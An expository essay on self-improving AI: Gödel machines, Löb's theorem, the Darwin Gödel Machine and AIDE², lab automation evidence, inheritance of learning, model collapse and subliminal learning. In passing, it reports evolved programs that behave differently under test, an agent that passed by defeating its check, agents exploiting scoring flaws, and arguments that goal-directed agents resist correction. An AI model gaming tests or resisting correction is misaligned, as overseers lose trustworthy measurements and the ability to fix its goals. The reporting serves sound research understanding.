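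*Modelling the emergence of open-ended cultural evolution* (2025) describes a model of human culture in which complexity keeps rising if random disturbances keep making new improvements possible and there are enough resources to find and adopt them. But the simulation stops at 10,000 generations or at a fixed ceiling on complexity, so it cannot show that growth would continue forever. Cicala and colleagues also acknowledge that their system has a ceiling, partly because its programs had only 32 bytes.

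### What carries over to AI

Parasitism and more efficient copying evolved in Tierra without anyone intending them, and so, in the Z80 experiment, did programs that behaved differently when tested. These behaviours required only copying, variation and a selection rule that favoured them, not intelligence or a wish to deceive. AI systems that people select by testing can also come to behave differently when tested, whenever something distinguishes the test from ordinary use.

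However, these programs had a lot of help from their designer and the software that ran them. Ray designed a language that tolerated mutations, which almost always break a computer virus. He also kept evolution inside a simulated machine because he feared that programs evolving in real machine code could become viruses that would be hard to eradicate. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) points out that the software running such programs performs most of the functions of von Neumann's constructor. In Tierra, that software also allocated memory, assigned a processor to each new program and removed dead ones.

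The Z80 results show that evolution can work with the instructions of a real processor, but only in very short programs and a forgiving environment. For example, an instruction that pointed outside the 64 bytes of shared memory wrapped around to an address inside that memory instead of causing a crash. AI models have billions of weights and run on computers whose owners can delete them, so they could not arise or spread as these programs did.

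Evolution in digital worlds has stalled, but this is only weak evidence that AI lineages would stall too. Tierra's programs had little to adapt to except one another, whereas AI agents work on software, markets and human requests, which keep changing. AI agents also don't need to wait for a lucky copying error, since they can change their own code and test the change before keeping it.

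## How machines rewrite their own programs

A program that edits its own code needs a way to decide which edits to keep. In Tierra, competition for memory and processor time determined which ones survived. A program could also judge an edit before adopting it, by proving that the edit is an improvement or by testing the edited version. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, relies on proof, while the self-rewriting AI agents that researchers have built since 2025 mostly rely on tests.

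### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can change any part of itself, including the part that decides on changes. One component, the problem solver, interacts with the outside world by any ordinary method, such as trial and error. The other, the proof searcher, looks for better versions of the whole program. Its proofs start from axioms, which are statements taken for granted. The designer supplies these axioms, which describe what each hardware instruction does, the program's initial code, the environment and the goal.

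The goal takes the form of a utility function, a number that rates the machine's prospects. Schmidhuber's main example is expected future reward:

u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + ... + r(T)]

Here r(t) is the machine's reward at time t, T is the end of its life, and E is the average over possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. The machine runs the following loop.

1. The searcher tries out short programs that write proofs. Each can also write a candidate replacement for the machine's code.
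2. A proof grows only by adding an axiom, a valid inference or a reading of the machine's own memory, so no invalid step can enter it.
3. The searcher checks whether the proof has reached a "target theorem". This states that, at a given time, switching to the candidate has higher utility than leaving the code alone and searching on.
4. If that time has not yet passed, the machine hands control to the candidate, which may overwrite everything, including the searcher.

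The machine can hold a full description of its own code for the same reason that a program can print itself.

Schmidhuber proved that any rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal". The alternative to switching to the new program is to continue the search, and the utility of continuing includes the value of any better rewrite the search might find later. If waiting were better, the target theorem, which states that switching now has higher utility, would be false, and sound axioms would not yield a proof of it. Utility covers the rest of the machine's life, so the proof also has to account for all the later rewrites that a change makes possible. This addresses the concern that one change might spoil later ones.

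This claim is only about how a rewrite compares with what the machine's own search would go on to find, not with the best program anyone could write. It also applies only to rewrites the machine makes, and the machine might never make one.

Useful proofs can be hard or impossible to find. The logician Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The machine must therefore pass over some improvements even with unlimited time, because it cannot prove their benefit, and it misses many more when time is limited. Schmidhuber's searcher gives each proof-writing program a share of time equal to its probability, which shrinks as programs get longer. If the right program has probability P and needs f steps, the search takes on the order of f/P steps. For a program of 100 instructions drawn from a set of 10, P is 10⁻¹⁰⁰,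 so the search would take about 10¹⁰⁰ times as long as running the program itself.

Schmidhuber replied that the machine can speed up its own searcher, and that some improvements are easy to prove. If a change doubles the speed of a subroutine and takes almost no time to make, the proof need not calculate the exact utility of making the change or of keeping the old code. But the machine still has to find its first proof with its original, slow searcher. It also needs axioms that describe its environment well enough to show what a change will do.

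### Trusting a successor

A further difficulty arises if the replacement will also act on proofs, because the machine then has to trust proofs it has not seen. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 limits this trust. It states that if a formal system can prove, for some claim P, that "if P is provable in this system, then P is true", then the system can also prove P itself.

1. Construct a sentence S that means "if S is provable, then P is true".
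2. Suppose S is provable. The system can then also prove that S is provable. Together, these two proofs give P, so P is provable.
3. By assumption, P is true if it is provable. So if S is provable, P is true.
4. Step 3 has just proved S. The system can therefore prove that S is provable, and step 3 then gives P.

If a system could prove that everything it proves is true, it could prove every claim, including 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore cannot prove this about itself.

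In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied an AI agent that takes an action only after proving that the action serves its goal. They asked whether it could build a successor that follows the same rule, so that each agent could build the next. The parent cannot check the successor's actions one by one in advance. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains that it must instead prove that whenever the successor judges an action to serve the goal, the judgement is correct. Löb's theorem rules this out if both agents use the same axioms. The parent can prove this for a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation can prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to construct an endless series of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a fixed level of proving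 power.

The obstacle affects more than machines that search for proofs. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), the standard logics of knowledge and belief in game theory, computer science and philosophy become inconsistent once agents can reason about sentences like S. The paper offers two replacements that avoid the problem.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objected that AI's recent successes came from statistical learning, not logic. An agent's proofs about the world also depend on assumed probabilities, so they are no more reliable than statistical estimates. The objection has held up so far, since recent self-rewriting agents judge their changes by evidence rather than proof, though they still have to decide whether to trust a successor.

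### Whether a machine would keep its goals

A machine that can rewrite everything could also rewrite its goal. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that a goal-directed system would usually avoid changing its goal and would try to stop others from changing it. The system judges any change by its present goal, which it is less likely to reach if its future self pursues another one. For example, an agent that values books would resist a change that made it enjoy burning them. Schmidhuber's machine likewise may replace its utility function only if the new one is provably better by the standard of the old one.

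A self-modifying machine can keep its goal and still lose abilities. Schmidhuber noted that if an environment gives the most reward for repeating one simple action forever, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

Omohundro's argument assumes that the system foresees what a change of goal would do and judges the outcome by its current goal. A system that judged the future by the goal it would have then might adopt one that is easy to satisfy. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) argues that designers who overlook self-modification are likely to build agents that value the future in one of two faulty ways. It also defines ways of valuing the future for which every optimal agent leaves itself essentially unmodified. But if the designers chose the wrong goal, an agent that protects its goal will also resist their attempts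 to correct it. How far this applies to language models is uncertain, because their behaviour comes from training and not from a written utility function.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced proof with testing in *Darwin Gödel Machine* because most changes to an AI system cannot be proved in practice to help. For instance, a testing tool that suits one setup may confuse an agent in another.

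The system improves coding agents. Each agent consists of a language model, whose weights never change, and a scaffold, the code that gives the model its instructions, tools and procedures. The original agent had one tool for running commands and another that could edit a file only by replacing all of it. The system keeps an archive of agents, starting with this one, and repeats five steps.

1. It chooses a parent from the archive. It favours agents with high scores and few working offspring, but every agent has some chance.
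2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. The parent writes the feature into its own code, which produces a child.
4. The system tests the child on 10 programming tasks. If it passes this stage, it faces 50 more, and the strongest agents face a further 140.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

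The two main experiments ran for 80 rounds each. One used SWE-bench, in which agents fix problems in existing software projects, and took about two weeks. The other used Polyglot, a set of smaller exercises in several programming languages. The numbers of tasks in step 4 are for SWE-bench. Zhang and colleagues also tested the best agents with other language models and on the benchmark not used in their evolution.

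| Test | Original agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, same model as in the run | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |

The agents had given themselves tools for viewing and replacing parts of a file. They had also learned to make several attempts at a task and have another model choose the best.

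Two control experiments each removed one part of the design. In one, the original agent made all the changes instead of the improved agents, and progress soon tapered off. In the other, the system kept only the latest working version instead of an archive, so one bad change held back every version after it. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents. As in Avida, a change that lowered performance could lead to a later gain if the programs carrying it survived.

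According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI concluded in February 2026 that the standard version of SWE-bench had lost its value, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI checked rejected correct solutions. The scores are therefore a poor guide to absolute ability. The rise from 20 to 50 percent is better evidence of improvement, since the same model powered both agents and had seen the same problems.

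The tests could also mislead the system itself. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues found that one descendant got a perfect score by defeating the check instead of fixing the fault.

### AIDE² and other successors

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system built at the company Weco AI to improve agents that do AI research, such as training a model to reach a target score. In an inner loop, an agent has a fixed budget in dollars to improve the code for each of a set of tasks. It sees a public score for each attempt and submits one solution, which the system scores on hidden data. The agent's grade is its average hidden score. In an outer loop, another agent proposes a rewrite of the best inner agent so far, and the system adopts the rewrite only if the grade rises.

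The system ran for 8 days without human help, trying 99 rewrites and accepting seven, which raised the score from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own research agent, the product of two years of human work, scored 0.749 on the same tasks. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites. The final agent matched or beat the human-built one on four other benchmarks, including a weather-forecasting problem unlike any of the selection tasks.

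The rewrites changed how the agent searched and what it read. The original always worked on its highest-scoring attempt and reread its entire history at every step. The final agent divided its effort among five strategies and read a short summary, which made its prompts up to about 50 times shorter. It also exploited scoring flaws less often on a separate set of tasks, where agents could raise a speed score without speeding up the program that used their code. The rate fell from 55 to 32 percent, compared with 39 percent for the human-built agent. The loop had not selected for this, so hidden scoring may reward honest solutions. Srikanth and colleagues could not tell which rewrites caused the drop.

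Good's intelligence explosion requires each machine to be better at making improvements than the last. In the main run, the human-built agent proposed every rewrite of another agent but was never rewritten itself. Srikanth and colleagues also tested having an improved agent propose the rewrites. Over three runs of 50 steps, it reached an average grade of 0.780, compared with 0.782 for the human-built agent. It got near its final grade in about 20 steps instead of 40, but they called the result inconclusive because there were so few runs.

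Other systems differ mainly in what can change and how they choose what to keep. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people fixed the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a variant, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that judges agents by the success of all their descendants. *Hyperagents* (2026) puts the agent that does the task and the agent that proposes changes into one editable program, so the procedure for making improvements can itself improve. The combined program also made progress outside coding, in tasks such as reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots.

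Testing every candidate takes a lot of computing, so two systems develop new agents without scoring them. In *SelfSearch* (2026), an agent modifies itself using records of its earlier attempts at self-improvement. After ten generations, its agents matched OpenAI's Codex, which had the best of nine coding-agent scaffolds in a public comparison. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system that builds the next agent by reasoning about the code of existing ones, without running candidates on tasks. Such systems can still check whether a tool works, but they have no overall measure for detecting when a generation has got worse.

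### What a test can guarantee

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) proved that no automatic gate can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. Their proof uses the recursion theorem, which lets a program refer to its own code. Suppose an agent performs badly, and its proposed replacement runs the gate on its own code, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. The gate must either accept a replacement that is no improvement or reject one that is. Letting the gate decide partly by chance does not help.

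Guarantees are possible again if the gate runs each candidate for a fixed time and considers only a fixed number of them, but they cover only the score measured within those limits. Moser and colleagues constructed a series of updates in which this score rises at every step while true performance falls. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* reaches a related result about search towards a wrong target.

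The theorem concerns worst cases and does not show that a gate will often fail in practice. Schmidhuber argued that similar limits on proof concern infinitely many possible cases, whereas a real machine meets only a limited number in its lifetime. A gate can also avoid all false approvals if it is allowed to miss real improvements. The Gödel machine works this way, but it may never change as a result. The Darwin Gödel Machine accepts mistakes into its archive and makes progress.

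### How much of AI research runs without people

All these agents rewrote their scaffolds, not their models' weights. Zhang and colleagues left training to future work because it requires so much computing power. The best evidence on whether the larger loop, which includes training, can run without people comes from the companies that train new models.

In October 2026 Google DeepMind published a safety report on its model Gemini 4 Argon. According to the Russian article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), AI wrote more than 75 percent of the lab's production code, but about 88 percent of changes still needed human input. Staff delegated 11.9 percent of change requests entirely to agents in September, up from 7.5 percent in April. People still chose research directions, designed experiments and diagnosed problems in training.

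The lab judged from a survey of 12 senior leaders and specialists that its research had not accelerated significantly overall. Its index of 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since 1 April, about 30 percent faster than the previous 0.091, but the difference was not statistically significant.

In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His remark gives a different impression from the October figures, but those stop in September, so both accounts could be true. Still, an executive's remark about his own company's products is weaker evidence than the lab's measurements.

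Evidence of a speed-up is stronger at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined the company's internal data for 11 weeks and published its findings on 5 November. As Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but this estimate was very uncertain.

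Anthropic's researchers used AI mostly as an assistant, although The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as seeing "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

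METR's own estimate has weaknesses too. It relies on an index of tasks that are easy to check, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details could give other developers "a roadmap".

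Forecasts changed quickly in response to METR's report. Early in the year, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave mid-2028 as one forecaster's median date for an AI so good at coding that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than give it up. In August the project reported that its forecasts had barely changed. On 10 November, five days after METR's report, an update from the project predicted an intelligence explosion in 2027. All its authors now expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive that year, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development.

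Their main evidence was the estimated speed-up at a single company, and outsiders cannot examine most of the data behind it. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed that the dates should be earlier but put the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. Without a slowdown, thezvi would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028.

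## How learned knowledge is inherited in organisms and in machines

When a self-rewriting agent improves its own code, its successor starts with the improvement. Animals are seldom born with what their parents learned or developed during life. A blacksmith who hammers for thirty years develops a strong right arm, but his children are born with ordinary arms and no knowledge of metalworking.

### Why the body does not rewrite its genes

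In the embryos of vertebrates and many other animals, the cells that will produce eggs or sperm become separate from the rest of the body. The German biologist August Weismann proposed in the 1880s that hereditary information passes from these germ cells to the body but never back. He cut off the tails of rodents and found that their young still grew tails of normal length. Koonin and Wolf (2009), in *Is evolution Darwinian or/and Lamarckian?*, point out that this experiment did not really test Lamarck's idea, which was about useful changes that come from using an organ, not about injuries.

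Some organisms, including plants, sponges and flatworms, lack this early separation, according to *Mutations in coral soma and sperm imply lifelong stem cell renewal*. So a mutation in a plant's shoot can end up in its seeds. But such a mutation arises by chance, so it does not record anything the plant adapted to during its life.

Even if a body could alter the DNA in its germ cells, it would have trouble encoding what it had acquired. Practice changes connections in the brain, but no single gene sets the strength of a single connection. Hinton and Nowlan explained in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987) that an organism would have to work backward through learning and development to find the genes that would have produced the learned trait. Von Neumann's self-copying machine would have the same difficulty updating its tape.

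### Organisms that do inherit acquired traits

Koonin and Wolf set three criteria for Lamarckian inheritance in the genes. Something in the environment must cause a heritable change, the change must affect particular genes, and it must help the organism cope with whatever caused it. CRISPR, a defence against viruses found in bacteria and archaea (another group of single-celled organisms), appears to meet all three.

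1. A virus attacks, and the cell inserts a short piece of the virus's DNA at a particular place in its own genome.
2. The cell makes RNA copies of the piece. If the same virus returns, the RNA guides enzymes to the matching DNA, and they cut it.
3. When the cell divides, its daughters inherit the piece and with it the resistance.

This inheritance is short-lived. Even closely related bacteria carry different pieces, probably because a single mutation makes a piece useless and nothing preserves it once the virus has gone. In a later article, *Just how Lamarckian is CRISPR-Cas immunity*, Koonin and Wolf narrowed their claim to the CRISPR systems that favour foreign DNA. Other systems take up pieces at random, including some from the cell's own genome, and the cells that attack themselves die, so the immunity in those systems results partly from ordinary Darwinian selection.

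Animals have a similar defence in their germ cells against stretches of DNA that copy themselves around the genome. Small RNA molecules can also carry resistance to a virus through several generations without changing the DNA. Whether RNA can pass on learned behaviour is a harder question, which researchers have studied in *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long.

Untrained worms are attracted to a harmful strain of bacteria called PA14, but after a day's exposure they avoid it. In 2019, Coleen Murphy's group at Princeton reported that up to four generations of descendants also avoid PA14 without ever having encountered it (recounted in MacNeil, 2025, *Twists and turns in the story of learned avoidance*). In *Reported transgenerational responses to Pseudomonas aeruginosa in Caenorhabditis elegans are not robust*, Gainey, Shubin and Hunter (2025) found the avoidance in the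 trained worms' offspring but not consistently in later generations.

Murphy's group blamed a change in procedure. It had used a chemical that immobilises worms at the first patch of bacteria they reach, whereas Hunter's team mostly chilled the worms at the end of the test. Worms in the chilled tests could touch PA14, learn to avoid it and move away, so the untrained worms might have learned the avoidance during the test. Another laboratory then followed the original method and found the avoidance in the second generation, though it was weaker than in the trained worms, according to *Independent validation of transgenerational inheritance of learned pathogen avoidance in Caenorhabditis elegans*. MacNeil considers this important support. But Hunter's team also used the chemical in a few tests and still saw no effect in the second generation, so the inheritance may depend on conditions not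 yet identified.

The evidence for mammals is weaker. Bird (2024), in *Transgenerational epigenetic inheritance*, judged it still inconclusive for many of the proposed ways the environment might alter what offspring inherit.

Humans get around these barriers through culture. The blacksmith cannot pass on the strength of his arm, but he can teach his trade, and people he never meets can learn it from books. Thomsen and Rasmussen (2023), in *Dynamics of Darwinian versus Baldwinian versus Lamarckian evolution*, contrast human biological evolution, which takes thousands of years, with technology, which can change within decades. They note that researchers disagree about whether to call culture Lamarckian. Each generation of apprentices must spend years rebuilding the skill by watching, listening and practising, because teaching does not copy the state of the teacher's brain.

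### How learning can steer evolution without being inherited

Learning can also affect genetic evolution when offspring do not inherit what their parents learned. The psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed this in 1896. Turney, in *How to Shift Bias*, divides the Baldwin effect into two parts. First, an animal with an incomplete instinct can fill the gaps by learning, so the incomplete instinct already helps it survive. Second, learning takes time and energy and involves mistakes, so if the environment stays the same, evolution tends to replace the learned part with an inborn one.

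Hinton and Nowlan built the first computer model of the Baldwin effect. Each organism had a neural network with 20 possible connections, and only one of the 1,048,576 possible arrangements was useful. A separate gene controlled each connection and came in three versions. Version 1 made the connection, which was the correct setting, version 0 left it out, and version ? let the organism set it during its life.

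The population had 1,000 organisms. At the start, half of all genes were ?, and the rest were divided equally between 0 and 1. Each organism tried up to 1,000 random settings of its switches and stopped if it found the right arrangement. An organism that succeeded after i guesses had a fitness of

F = 1 + 19 × (1,000 − i)/1,000

so an organism born with the right arrangement scored 20 and one that never found it scored 1. Offspring received a mixture of their parents' genes but none of the settings their parents had found.

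After 50 generations, the wrong version of each gene had almost vanished. About 55 percent of genes were correct and 45 percent were still ?, which left the organism to set those switches by guessing. A typical organism had nine switches left to set, which meant 512 possible settings, so it usually found the right one within 1,000 guesses. Average fitness was about 11.6. Without learning, it would have stayed near 1, because 50 generations of 1,000 organisms make only 50,000 tries at a one-in-a-million arrangement.

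Learning helped by giving an advantage to organisms whose genes were nearly all correct. Without learning, an organism with 19 correct genes and one wrong one does no better than an organism with none correct. If the last gene is ? instead, which leaves that switch to be set by learning, the organism soon finds the correct setting. Each ? replaced by a correct gene halves the number of settings left to search. Once only a few ? genes remain, guessing is so quick that selection only weakly favors replacing them with correct ones. In a run ten times as long, Inman Harvey found that the share of ? continued to fall but never reached zero, because mutation kept reintroducing it.

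Hinton and Nowlan reported that evolution without learning never solved the problem. They argued that even if a perfect organism appeared, mating would break up its genes. *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution* (Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari, 2014) showed that this argument is wrong. A perfect organism that mates with a random partner has about a 1 in 19 chance of producing a perfect offspring. Its fitness of 20 gives it about 20 matings, so it leaves slightly more than one perfect offspring on average. In simulations without learning, the correct genes took over in 14 of 100 runs within 150 generations. Learning therefore makes success in this model much more reliable but isn't essential.

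The model is also deliberately extreme. Santos and colleagues found no clear evidence of the Baldwin effect in nature. *The revival of the Baldwin Effect* (2017) adds that most quantitative studies tracked how common each version of a gene became, rather than the chance that a learned behaviour would become inborn throughout the population.

The organisms in the model also need to recognise the right arrangement. Hinton and Nowlan acknowledged that this ability has to exist before learning can help. The self-rewriting agents have a comparable requirement, which their designers meet with tests. A developer could produce a Baldwin effect in AI by choosing the base models that are easiest to fine-tune and throwing away the fine-tuned versions. But developers have little reason to do this, because they can keep what the model has learned.

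### How machines pass on what they learn

AI models avoid the translation problem because developers copy the same weights that training changes. Developers can pass on learning in at least five ways.

A copy of a model's weights file matches the original exactly, so it includes everything the parent model learned in training, whether useful or harmful. It does not include anything a running copy has processed since then.

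**Further training.** Fine-tuning adds to what the parent learned, but it can also damage old abilities. Developers often save money with a method called LoRA, which freezes the parent's weights and trains a small correction. For one table of weights W₀, the new table is

W = W₀ + (α/r) × B × A

where B and A are two narrow tables, α sets the strength of the correction and r, the rank, sets its size. If W₀ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it holds 16 million weights. At rank 8, B and A hold 64,000 numbers between them, or 0.4 percent as many. Developers can share the correction as a small file, but it fits only models with the same W₀.

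In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs, much as an apprentice learns from a blacksmith's work. The student can have a different design and come from a different company. It learns from the teacher only what the outputs reveal, and both running the teacher and training the student cost money.

**Merging.** Developers can average the weights of two fine-tuned models to combine their skills. If both models started from base weights θ₀ and ended at θ₁ and θ₂, the simplest merger is

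θ = θ₀ + ½(θ₁ − θ₀) + ½(θ₂ − θ₀)

which equals their average. This usually requires a shared base. Two networks trained separately can store the same skill in different places, so averaging them tends to ruin both. Sexual reproduction has a similar restriction, since the parents' chromosomes have to match. A merged model has at least two parents, so a family that includes one is no longer a simple tree.

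**Code, notes and skill files.** An agent can leave its successor code, notes on what worked, or skill files, which are written instructions to read when it meets a particular kind of task. Any capable model can use these files, but how much they help depends on the model. The code that evolved in the Darwin Gödel Machine, for instance, helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet far more than it helped o3-mini.

The table compares these channels with genes and culture. Capacity means how much one transfer can carry.

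| Channel | Fidelity | Capacity | Cost | Parents | Exchange between unrelated lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genes in animals | Very high | About 0.75 gigabytes for one set of human genes | Growing a new body | One or two | Rare |
| Genes in bacteria | Very high | Usually a few megabytes or less | One cell division | One, plus any donors of genes | Common |
| Human culture | Variable, higher with writing | What a person can learn in a lifetime | Years of teaching and practice | Many | Common |
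| Copying weights | Exact | The whole model | Very low | One | None, since the whole model is copied |
| Further training | Partial | The whole model, plus new data | Low to very high | One, plus the sources of the data | Possible through the data |
| Distillation | Partial | What the outputs reveal | Running a teacher and training a student | One or more teachers | Possible |
| Merging | Unpredictable | The whole model | Low | Two or more | Difficult without a shared base |
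| Code, notes and skill files | Exact text, variable effect | What an agent can find and read | Very low | Any number | Easy |

A model with 7 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes, nearly 20 times as much as the human genes in the table. But storage size is a poor measure of useful content, because both genomes and neural networks contain a lot of redundancy.

Bacteria are the closest biological match for exchange between AI families. They often pick up genes from other species. Koonin and Wolf call this partly Lamarckian because the environment affects which genes a cell acquires, and some of those genes help the cell grow in that environment. AI families also mix without anyone intending it. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) describes how AI-generated text spreads across the internet and enters the training data of later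 models. A new model can therefore inherit from several earlier generations at once, and from models made by other companies.

### Separating selection from transmission

A population can improve because its better members have more offspring or because offspring differ from their parents. The American scientist George Price published an equation in 1970 that separates these two causes. If z is a trait, such as skill, and w is the number of offspring an individual leaves, the change in the population's average skill over one generation is

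Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄

z̄ and w̄ are the averages of z and w. Cov(w, z) is the covariance, which is positive when skilled individuals have more offspring than unskilled ones. Δz is the difference between a parent's skill and the average skill of its offspring, and E is the average over all parents. The first term measures selection and the second measures transmission.

Suppose a population of AI agents consists of two groups of equal size. Agents in the first group have a skill of 0.2 and leave one copy each, while agents in the second have a skill of 0.6 and leave three copies each.

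- Average skill is 0.4 and the average number of offspring is 2.
- The average of w × z is (1 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.6)/2 = 1.0. Subtracting 2 × 0.4 gives a covariance of 0.2.
- The selection term is 0.2/2 = 0.1. If the copies are exact, Δz is zero and average skill rises from 0.4 to 0.5.
- If every agent learns something worth 0.1 and passes it on, the transmission term adds 0.1 and the new average is 0.6.
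- If copying loses 0.15 of skill each time, the transmission term is −0.15 and the new average is 0.35.

In the last case the skilled agents still have three times as many offspring, but the population gets worse. Selection can make up for a copying loss of at most 0.1 in this example.

Selection also reduces the variation it depends on. If copying is exact and the skilled group keeps leaving three copies for every one, average skill rises from 0.5 to 0.56 in the next generation and then to about 0.586, but it can never pass 0.6, the skill of the best agents at the start. An inherited gain of 0.1 per generation could raise it beyond that limit. Inherited learning therefore affects how skilled a lineage can become as well as how fast it adapts, provided that each generation learns something new.

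The equation is true by definition, so it cannot predict what will happen. Researchers have to measure w and Δz, and both can change from one generation to the next. The equation is also harder to apply when an offspring has several parents, as in merging, because researchers have to decide how much of the offspring to attribute to each parent.

### What gets lost

Training models on other models' output can make the transmission term negative. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a language model with 125 million weights on Wikipedia text, used it to generate a dataset of the same size, and trained the next model on that, repeating the process for nine generations. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting real text. Fine-tuning on the real text had reduced perplexity from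 115 to 34, but training on generated text raised it by 20 to 28 points. The researchers called this deterioration model collapse.

When each model learns from text generated by the previous one, rare features of the text disappear first. If an expression makes up one part in 10,000 of the text and a model generates 10,000 samples, there is about a 37 percent chance that the expression never appears, and the next model cannot learn it. In the simplest mathematical version, where each model copies the proportions in its data perfectly, chance eventually removes every possibility except one. Genetic variants vanish from small populations in the same way.

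Shumailov's team also ran a version in which each generation saw a random 10 percent of the original data, and performance fell only slightly. Later work has focused on such mixtures because developers normally keep their old data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues trained a series of small language models on children's stories. The models got steadily worse when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but when the output was added to the earlier data, later models were as good as the first or better. Keeping the earlier data only partly protected models that generated pictures of faces. Their errors still grew slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared.

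Keeping old data prevents collapse but adds no new information. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, analysed a simple model that estimates how often each word follows a given context. Each generation trains on n examples, of which a share α is fresh human text and the rest comes from the previous model. If R₀ is the first model's average squared error, the error eventually settles at

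R = R₀ / (1 − ((n − 1)/n) × (1 − α)²)

For large n, this gives an error about 1.3 times the original if half of the data is fresh human text, and about 5.3 times if a tenth is. With no fresh human text, the error grows to n times the original. But if the dataset grows with each generation and the share of human text stays above some fixed level, the error falls towards zero.

Other theoretical work is less encouraging. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) describes "strong model collapse", in which even a small share of synthetic data stops a model from improving as its dataset grows. Training in two stages instead of on a mixture of real and synthetic data avoids the problem. The disagreement may also come from different assumptions about the synthetic data, which in Bakshi and Chakraborty's analysis improves as the models do.

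Large experiments suggest that the kind of synthetic text matters. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models of up to 3 billion weights for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. With large datasets, models trained on one-third rephrased web pages and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same accuracy 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Textbooks written entirely by an AI model gave worse results as two-thirds of the data than as one-third. Rephrasing keeps the information that people put into a page, which may explain the difference.

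These experiments covered only one generation. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) found that models maintained their performance for one to three rounds of training with 10 to 20 percent synthetic data, but predicts that small losses would add up over five or ten. A lineage trained only on its own output would probably decline unless an outside source, such as a test or new data, supplied information the parent lacked.

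### What gets through unnoticed

Distillation can also pass on traits that nobody meant to include. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, then train a student model on the remaining lists without showing it the instruction. In some cases, the student then names cats as its favourite animal far more often than before.

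The lists never mention cats, but the teacher's instruction slightly changes which numbers it picks. Other researchers traced the effect to the positions where teachers with different preferences would choose different digits, and the effect disappeared when they left those positions out of training. According to *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026), much of the theory assumes that teacher and student start from the same weights. When they do, adjusting the student to produce numbers more like the teacher's tends to make its other behaviour more like the teacher's too.

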